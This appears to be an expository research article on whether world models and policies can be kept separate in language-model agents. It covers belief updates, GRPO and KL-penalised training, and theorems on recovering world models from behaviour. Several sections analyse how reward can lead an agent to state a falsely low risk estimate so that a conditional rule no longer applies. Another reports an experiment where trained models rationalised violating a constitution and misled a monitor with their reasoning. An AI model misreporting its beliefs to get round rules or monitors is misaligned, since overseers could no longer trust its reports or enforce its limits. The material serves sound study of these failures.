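# Whether world model and policy can be separated in language-model agents

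## World model, policy and what it would mean to separate them

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a task by writing text, some of which other software carries out as commands. To do this well, it has to predict things, such as whether a file is in use or what a command will return, and choose what to do next. Engineers in control theory and robotics traditionally built separate components for prediction and choice. In a language-model agent, one neural network usually does both, and developers train it by rewarding finished tasks. The problem of separation is whether reward can shape the agent's choices without also distorting its predictions.

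### How a language-model agent is made

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent into a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, passes the model's commands to outside tools and returns the results.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, so that it gives more probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing. This objective isn't specific to agents, but it can be applied to an agent's history written out as a task followed by alternating observations and actions. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction on this sequence teaches two skills with one set of weights.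 The network learns what an actor would do from predicting the actions and how the world responds from predicting the observations. Zhu cautions that plausible continuations may be inaccurate, particularly after unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an episode starts with a prompt. The model writes a turn, such as a search query or a tool call, the environment returns an observation, and the two alternate until the episode ends. The task reward, a single number given only at the end of the episode, scores whether the model completed the task. Training changes the weights to raise the average reward. The base model is the network before reinforcement learning.

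Developers normally exclude observations from the update. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), observations enter the model's context but receive no probability. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Reward can still affect prediction, because the update changes weights that predictions also depend on. An agent also writes many of its predictions in its own turns, so training treats a sentence like "this file is probably idle" as part of the action.

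The policy is the rule, here computed by a network, that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. The world model is whatever in the system predicts what is the case and what would follow from an action. Usage of the second term varies a good deal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", ask only that the network represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions aside. On their definition a network contains a world model if some simple function recovers that state from its internal activity. (Whether every capable agent must contain one is a matter for theorems.)

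Researchers usually look for such a representation with a linear probe. They record the network's internal activity on many inputs for which the right answer is known, then fit a simple classifier to predict a property from that activity, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works, the information is present in the activity. But as Li and colleagues stress, if the property is just as easy to read from the raw input, the result doesn't show that the network worked it out. A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes.

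### The textbook split

The classical design separates prediction from choice. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) consider a robot that cannot tell exactly where it is, and divide its controller into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. The policy chooses an action based only on the belief state.

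After taking action a and receiving observation o, the estimator computes a new probability for each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T is the chance that action a leads from state s to s′, and O is the chance of observing o after reaching s′. The sum gives the chance of reaching s′ based on the old belief and the action. Multiplying by O accounts for the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

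Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a robot in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other three squares apart, and it is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. After one move east, and before the robot looks, its probabilities of being in each of the four squares are about 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

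This calculation does not use reward. The same moves and observations produce the same belief whether the robot is rewarded or punished for reaching the goal. In one classical case, separating the belief update from the policy does not reduce performance. Zhu explains that when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the optimal controller combines the best state estimator with the controller that would be optimal if the state were known. In other cases, the policy may need the full belief state rather than a single best guess, but the update still does not use reward.

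The robot's goals still affect which observations it collects, so a robot with no reason to visit the first square will stay uncertain about it. Also, the textbook agent is given T and O, but a modern agent has to learn them, which raises the question of what trains them.

Agents of the Dreamer type train the world model on prediction and the policy inside the world model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on recorded play to predict the images, rewards and endings of Atari games. A second network, the actor, then trained on 15-step sequences generated by the world model, which was held fixed so that the actor's updates did not change it. However, the actor's play in the real games added to the data from which the world model learned. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023)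 uses the same arrangement. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings and never from its own play. One large network is first trained to predict video, then to imitate recorded actions and predict rewards as well. Finally, the network is frozen, and reinforcement learning changes only the small policy and value modules on top. Letting this last stage adjust the whole network brought small additional benefits but required more computation.

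### How reward can favour a false belief

A language-model agent in its ordinary form has no such division, and the training method shows why that might matter. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the current model produce several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage of sample i:

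Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a sample's tokens more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable. If every sample in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group, even if all the answers were wrong. Because samples are compared only with others for the same prompt, developers often draw many per prompt, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

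A hypothetical agent may delete a file only if the chance that the file is in use is at most 5%. For one file, the honest estimate is 30%. Deleting the file completes the task and earns a reward of 1, while leaving it alone earns 0. In three of eight samples, the agent writes "2%" and deletes the file. In the other five, it writes "30%" and leaves the file alone. The mean reward is 0.375, and subtracting it gives each sample with the false estimate an advantage of +0.625 and each honest one −0.375. (Dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.29 and −0.77, with the same signs.) After the model is updated on these advantages, it will write "2%" more often.

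Penalising bad outcomes would fix this only if the penalty were large enough. Suppose that deleting an idle file still earns 1 but deleting a file in use now earns −c. Deleting this file, which has a 30% chance of being in use, then earns 0.7 − 0.3c on average, which is positive when c is below about 2.33. With a penalty of 2, the agent would still gain from the false estimate. Deleting a file with a chance p of being in use earns a positive average reward when c is below (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 10% and 19 at the 5% limit. The designer would have to set c to at least 19 before reward stopped favouring deletions that the rule forbids, and a designer who could measure the harm that precisely would have less need of the rule.

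The update does not distinguish between changing the agent's belief and changing its choice. The agent could earn the same reward by writing "30%" and deleting anyway, which would at least break the rule openly. If the developers notice and give 0 to any sample that states more than 5% and then deletes, the agent can earn the reward only by giving a false estimate. Checking that the agent's actions match its statements can therefore push training towards false statements.

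Assigning credit more precisely would not obviously help. Ren and colleagues observe that GRPO and its relatives assign one shared advantage to a whole generated sequence, so the figure "2%" and the delete command receive equal credit. Other methods use a critic, a network that estimates the reward still to come at each token. In one search agent that Ren and colleagues trained, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within an episode. Even with a critic, then, an agent's estimate and the decision it makes in the same turn might get similar credit. A perfect critic would still credit the false figure, because the figure helped the agent get the reward.

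GRPO usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from a frozen reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it is zero when the two models agree. The penalty discourages a drift towards "2%", but it also discourages every other departure from the reference, whether the new output is true or false. The strength of this restraint depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the reference model produces three samples with the false estimate for every five of the other kind, and training maximises average reward minus β times the divergence. The best policy then writes the false estimate 62% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

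Such a model may have changed its stated belief, which is the probability it writes when asked, or its revealed belief, which is the probability that would make its actions sensible given the stakes. An agent that deletes a file under a penalty of 9, for example, acts as if the chance of use were below 10%, whatever it writes. The two beliefs can differ, and a linear probe might still find a trace of the honest estimate in the network's activity. But under a rule that depends on the agent's own estimate, a change in the stated belief alone is enough to permit the deletion.

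The worry extends to any conditional rule, such as "ask for approval if the change is risky" or "leave the system alone if customers depend on it". Wherever obeying the rule lowers reward, training favours samples in which the agent judges that the condition is not met. The agent can drift this way without planning to cheat, and its log would look like that of an obedient agent that had encountered very few risky changes.

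Howe and Carroll (2025) support part of this experimentally in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests or to prefer one side of a choice, such as the risky option over the safe one. At test time they gave the models a written constitution with the opposite instructions. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less, and increasingly misread it or played it down to justify what training had rewarded. One model argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness. A separate copy of Llama, used as a monitor, caught some violations when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answers when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable monitor was misled this way in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

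The experiment differs from the file example in ways that limit its conclusions. Howe and Carroll introduced the constitution only after training, so reward never acted on how the model applied it. Their main prompt also asked the model for the right answer before it went through the principles, which invites rationalisation; with a more direct prompt, the trend usually remained but was less smooth. Finally, they measured the quality of the model's arguments, as judged by another language model, whereas the file example concerns an estimate of fact. The experiment shows that rewarding a behaviour can also shift a model's justifications to support it, but other evidence is needed to establish whether reward changes what the model takes to be true.

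### Four senses of separation

People who propose separating world model and policy may mean any of four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Independence of answers means that the system's predictions do not depend on which outcomes earn it reward. Suppose developers train one copy of the file agent to free up disk space and another to preserve data, then show both the same file and the same evidence. Both copies should answer 30%. This is a property of behaviour, so a tester can check it without looking inside the system, and a single undivided network could in principle have it. The textbook belief update has this property by construction for any given history.

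A separate training signal means that no update computed from task reward changes the predictor. The +0.625 in the example may change how the agent uses an estimate, but not how it makes one. The predictor can still learn from an accuracy score, which compares its 30% estimate with whether the file turned out to be in use. It can even learn to predict reward, as the world model of Hafner and colleagues does for Atari, as long as its score depends on the accuracy of the prediction, not the size of the reward.

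Separate weights means that the predictor and the action chooser share no weights that training may change, though they may share frozen ones. A developer could, for instance, freeze a language model, train the policy in an adapter (LoRA), which is a small set of added weights, and switch the adapter off whenever the system makes a prediction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, warns that with shared weights the world model's errors enter the policy's updates directly and the two objectives compete for capacity, often unnoticed. Full division requires the policy to accept descriptions of the world in exactly the form that the predictor produces. It also doesn't guarantee a separate training signal. Even a predictor with entirely separate weights will learn to answer "2%" if developers reward it each time the agent that consults it completes a deletion.

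Separate data means that the policy's actions do not select what the predictor learns from. For example, a predictor scored purely on accuracy might find out whether a file was in use only when the agent deletes it. If the agent deletes mostly in temporary folders, where hardly any files are in use, the predictor will learn a low probability that is right for those folders but badly wrong elsewhere. The Atari agent of 2020 can make this kind of error because its dataset comes from its own play. Dreamer 4 avoids it by learning from fixed recordings, although these still reflect the choices of whoever made them.

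Separate training signals, weights and data do not make a predictor's answers independent of the goal if the predictor can see the goal. Human writing is full of people whose estimates are biased towards what they want, and a model trained on it may show the same bias when its prompt mentions an aim. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the task description to the predictions, so the current task can affect a forecast only through the agent's actions. In a language-model agent, by contrast, the task is normally at the top of the same context from which the model makes its predictions.

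## Theorems on recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

The choices of an agent trained only to act may still contain a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that they must if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, and gave a procedure for extracting the model by querying the agent. By a world model they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are T in the corridor robot example.

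### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities stay constant. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The agent sees the current state in full, receives a goal, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

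The agent must also be competent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

### Reading a probability off either-or choices

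Suppose that deleting a certain file crashes a service 30% of the time, and that the agent can restore everything and try again. A tester asks the agent either to take action A first and then delete the file 50 times with at most k crashes, or to take action B first and then delete it 50 times with more than k crashes. The agent can't control the number of crashes, so it does best to pick the likelier alternative. The tester can tell which one it picked from its first action alone.

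The tester repeats the question for larger and larger k. At k = 0 a competent agent picks B, because 50 deletions without a crash are almost impossible. The chance of at most 14 crashes is 45%, and of at most 15 is 57%, so the agent switches to A at k = 15. The tester's estimate is 15/50, or 30%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would give the same result, since it can pick the less likely alternative only when the two are almost equally likely. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole table of transition probabilities.

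If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the opening action adds one. With δ = 0.1, the denominator is 90, so a transition probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within about 0.075. An agent with δ = 0.9 gives the same guarantee at depth 901, so competence at longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate.

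For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is more than the probability. Fifty deletions that each have a 1% chance of a crash will finish without one 61% of the time, so the agent picks A even at k = 0, and the tester records a probability of zero. The agent would make the same choices if crashes were impossible, so rare events can be missing from the recovered model, and an agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned them. This is a serious gap for rules about rare harms. Even at the 5% limit in the earlier file rule, the bound is 3.2 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to one point would take goals more than 1,000 subgoals deep.

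Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. If all actions have the same chance of reaching it, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. So an agent that reliably picks the safer of two commands might have no usable estimate of how safe either one is, and it would need one to follow a rule with a numerical limit.

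Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. After 500 steps of experience, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10, and much deeper goals reduced it only to 0.155. After 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. By then an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned rather than from the extraction.

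The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because all of them failed completely on some goals, but the procedure still worked. The agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model built from their experience, so the experiment shows that questioning can recover a model that the designers put there. It doesn't test an agent trained only on reward.

### Random choices and hidden states

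Language models usually sample their outputs, and they see only what their tools return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that answers either-or questions by tossing a coin already achieves half the best success rate, and its choices carry no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. With a failure rate δ of 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5, and from 0.015 to about 0.049 for a probability of 0.01.

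The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve them by choosing the right first action and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts. It may never find out that it succeeded. It needs to know the probability only to choose the first action. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead, because when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

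Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original goals combine a huge number of orders of success and failure. In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, and the tester varies their lengths. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

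An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that is told how its environment has been altered and must respond well without retraining. If the agent's regret (the shortfall from the best achievable score) is small across a large set of such changes, its policy determines an approximate causal model of what would happen if someone intervened on each variable. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

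The method again looks for the point where the agent switches. Suppose one drug cures 40% of all patients, and another works only on patients with a certain gene. A tester varies the share of patients who have the gene. If the agent starts to prefer the second drug when that share passes one half, it acts as if the drug cures 80% of patients with the gene. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables that the score depends on, so it leaves out ordinary tool use, in which each command changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

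Both methods need an agent's responses to many goals or many altered environments, which is much more than ordinary logs provide. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on its patients, and considers which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models can agree on everything the AI has observed but differ about these new patients. In one, the first treatment gives a good outcome for 20% of them and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. No record of the AI's past behaviour could show which model it holds. The paper also proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an agent regards its decisions as harmful or fair.

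The difficulty grows when the tester doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model and a goal. An agent that deletes a file with a 30% chance of being in use may underestimate that chance, or it may estimate it correctly but give the harm little weight. In a related result, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

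### Information present without a separable part

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the model occupies a particular part of the network. Similarly, a shop's price list in dollars and euros contains the exchange rate, which can be recovered by dividing an item's euro price by its dollar price. But the rate isn't written in any one place, and changing it would mean changing every euro price.

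The procedure cannot detect whether an agent's world model and policy are separate. Suppose one agent consists of a state estimator and a policy with no shared weights, while a second mixes both functions throughout a single network. If the two agents make the same choices for every goal, the tester will extract the same model from both. Since a network computes its choices from its internal activity, that activity must also contain the information in the model, but a linear probe may not be able to read it. Levine likewise points out that the causal theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

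The theorem limits how far reward can distort a generally competent agent. If the agent acted as if the chance of a crash were 2%, it would switch to A at k = 1. At the true rate of 30%, the chance of at most one crash in 50 deletions is less than one in a million, so the agent would almost certainly fail, while the other choice would almost certainly succeed. Two copies trained for different tasks would also have to agree approximately, as long as both stayed competent at all the relevant goals. But reinforcement learning rewards only the tasks in its training set, and an agent could become worse at other goals without anyone noticing.

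Richens and colleagues offer a variant that may suit this problem better. It assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model, but a tester can no longer check the assumption by measuring how often the agent succeeds. Neither version constrains what the agent writes when asked for a probability, so its stated belief can still differ from the belief the tester infers from its choices.

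A tester could save the extracted probabilities and use them as a separate predictor, which later rewards would not change. The agent would still act on whatever its weights encode.

### Questioning a language model

The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. A tester who halves the range of k with each question needs about six questions per combination, or 12,000 in total. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language-model agent as acting on the current observation and a limited number of earlier turns. If every possible text of 1,000 tokens counts as a state, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for anyone to extract the full table.

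Other assumptions fail too. The environment can't always return to an earlier state, since a log keeps growing and an agent cannot unsend an email. A tester can reset a simulation, but then the result applies only to the simulation. Some of the goals also require the agent to cause crashes, and an agent trained to refuse such requests would not be competent at them in the theorem's sense.

A language model might also answer the either-or question by writing down a probability and doing the arithmetic. The procedure would then recover only the model's stated belief, which a tester could have asked for directly. Even if the model doesn't do this, its answer to an odd question about 50 deletions may not reflect the estimate behind its everyday decisions. The causal theorem also assumes unlimited exact answers, and Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled answers a tester would need.

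Training a language model to predict the next state directly may be more practical. *From Word to World* (2025) finds that models trained this way can keep track of text environments over long interactions, although their reliability depends on how much behaviour the training data covers and how complex the environment is. But this creates a new predictor, whose forecasts might not match the beliefs an existing agent acts on.

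Extraction looks more feasible for a few important transitions, such as whether deleting a particular kind of file causes a crash, and Lu and colleagues developed their method for this purpose. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses actions based only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail at a higher rate on some sufficiently deep goals. They therefore test competence one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, their agent found near-optimal routes when the key and door were at transitions that had passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at transitions that had failed.

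The method of Lu and colleagues can certify a transition, however, only if the tester already knows its true probability or has a good estimate of it. This is realistic in a simulator or where there are plenty of records, but not for a risk that no one has measured. Where such a figure exists, a tester could question an agent before and after reinforcement learning to check whether training had shifted its revealed estimate of the risk.

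## Formal reasons why predictions and choices mix in one network

A competent agent's predictions may depend on its actions and on what earns it reward, even if its choices contain an accurate world model. There are four formal arguments for how this can happen, one of which applies to a network that has never received reward.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it. The records don't include what the expert knew.

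The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has chosen box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty. The trouble starts when the model plays the game itself. It picks box 1 at random, and this choice enters its context just as the expert's did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is then

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

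The 1 is the chance that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1, and the 0 is the chance that the expert would open it if the prize were in box 2. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picks, although the real probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The model has conditioned on its action when it should have treated the action as an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who finds the sprinkler running learns something about the time of year, but someone who turns it on does not. The notation do(a) marks an action set from outside in this way. The model chose its box without knowing where the prize was, so the choice should leave the probability for each box at ½:

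P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

The error can persist over a long task. Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert at five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own play of machine 3 as the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, go up sixfold. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but the two effects together double them, so the model grows more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses. In two of three runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

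Language models can make this error because their context contains their own output alongside text written by others. People who write "this file is idle" have often checked, so an agent that writes the sentence as a guess may continue as if someone had checked the file. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then relies on the guess as fact.

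This could make an agent's answers depend on what it is rewarded for. A file agent rewarded for freeing space will start more deletions than a copy rewarded for preserving data. If each copy treats its own first step as a sign of what the file is like, the two will give different estimates of the file from the same evidence. A separate training signal would not prevent this, since the model in the box game learned only from prediction.

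Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who can see the hidden facts reveals what they would have done in its place. The loss compares the model's action probabilities with the expert's choice, and its predicted observations with what actually happens. A model trained this way learns to treat its own actions as interventions. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because they don't show what would have happened if the model had acted differently from the expert.

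Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions, without an expert, also improves its predictions. They trained a small network on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings for the other five were random and known only to the experts. The network learned to expect success after setting the last five, even when it was guessing. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced the KL divergence between its predictions of success and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate stayed at about 17%, barely changed.

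This is a good reply for agents that learn from live interaction, but it depends on training the network to predict outcomes, which developers don't do when they mask observations out of the loss. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion also matters less when observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, output from a tool that lists the processes using a file would outweigh the agent's guess.

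A model's predictions can legitimately depend on its policy. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, three diamonds in a row always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond wins only a quarter of the time. A model trained on these players and asked to act like a winner opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would follow an opening diamond with two more and win. Its forecast is right for the random players but wrong for its own play, because it would choose differently after the first card. Any forecast beyond the next step includes a forecast of the agent's own later choices, so answers can reasonably be expected to be independent of the policy only when the question specifies those choices.

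Treating every action as an intervention can also discard evidence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings. If two copies of a program each have to decide whether to cooperate, either copy's decision is good evidence of the other's. The same would hold for many copies of one agent working on the same servers. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that an idealised agent that makes such joint predictions can fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to sum to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence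 of actions.

### Reward multiplies the odds of a claim

Reinforcement learning adds a more direct route from reward to prediction. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider training that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy gives each text x the probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

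Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the text, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another cannot improve the objective, so r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every text. Solving for π(x) gives the formula.

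Z cancels when we compare two texts, so a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a text's odds against its rival by exp(1/β). Suppose the base model makes one claim with probability 0.1 and a rival claim with probability 0.9, and the first claim earns 1 more. At β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the first claim's probability becomes about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 0.999. The earlier figures for how often the file agent would write "2%" come from the same formula. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

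An agent's stated beliefs are part of the text, so the formula applies to them too. Training multiplies the probability of a claim by a factor proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over the texts that contain it. Suppose the file agent earns 1 for deleting and 0 otherwise, and that before training it writes "idle" 10% of the time and then always deletes. If it never deletes after writing "in use", training at β = 0.5 raises the probability of "idle" to 45%. If it deletes half the time after "in use", the probability rises only to 16%, and if it always deletes, it stays at 10%. Reward therefore distorts stated beliefs most when the agent consistently acts on them.

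Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets it the same way and notes that a strong penalty keeps the update small. But the update conditions on the text earning reward, which is the same as conditioning on its truth only if the reward tracks truth. Predictions and choices do not have separate training signals here, so as long as task reward changes the weights that produce a claim, the claim's odds will tend to follow the reward.

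One reply is that the tilt is selective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two texts have equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. A claim that makes no difference to reward therefore keeps its relative odds, which should protect most of a model's knowledge during training on any one task. Claims about rules get little of this protection, though, because whether a rule applies often decides whether the agent can finish the task.

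Another reply is that the formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that training with an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as training without one and stopping early at the same KL divergence, so the KL that researchers measure after training is a better guide to the actual shift than β.

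The exact form of the penalty matters less. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have penalised the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference model's outputs. With that penalty, the probability of the claim in the example would reach about 59% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.1. Methods that preserve variety also leave the tilt in place. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. This keeps the model producing all equally rewarded answers, but a false claim with a higher reward than a true one still becomes more likely relative to it.

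### Facts that do not affect value

Reward can also make a world model poorer without making it say anything false in particular. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should not spend it on predicting everything. A value function v gives each state a number, usually the reward that the agent can expect from there on. Planning algorithms improve such estimates with the Bellman update:

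new v(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a policy might take in state s and the states s′ that might follow. The reward is r, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Two world models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in it.

Suppose that deleting a file has a 5% chance of crashing an internal tool and a 25% chance of crashing a customer service. If each crash reduces the agent's reward by 1, a model with the two probabilities swapped is value equivalent to the correct model, because the expected loss is 0.30 under both. The agent would plan equally well with either model. But under a rule against deletions with more than a 5% chance of affecting customers, an agent using the swapped model would wrongly judge this deletion to be allowed.

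Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a model to predict transitions as accurately as possible can fail to produce a value-equivalent model, even when the model has the capacity to be one. They also compared the two kinds of training in a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, using experience from random actions. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, particularly when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also cites as an advantage that such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. A designer with a small model may therefore get a better agent by basing the model's training on the task than by using a separate training signal.

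But under the same theory, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one as the set of policies and value functions grows, and eventually only the true model does. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free transition probabilities. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, matching the updates of every action for 10 independent value functions leaves at most 1,000 of these probabilities free, and doing so for 20 leaves none. An agent trained on many tasks with different stakes can therefore discard fewer facts, which fits the earlier theorem that broad competence requires an accurate model. In the file example, a single task that penalised the two crashes differently would expose the swap.

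Participants in an online forum disagreed about how far this applies to real networks, after a network trained to play the board game Othello well appeared to have a worse internal model of the board than one trained only to make legal moves. One participant suggested freezing the legal-move network and training extra layers to win. Another replied that the extra layers might ignore the board model, and that with enough training any agent would drop whatever did not help it win. For example, if Othello had a "win" button on the first move, the best agent would press it and learn nothing about the board.

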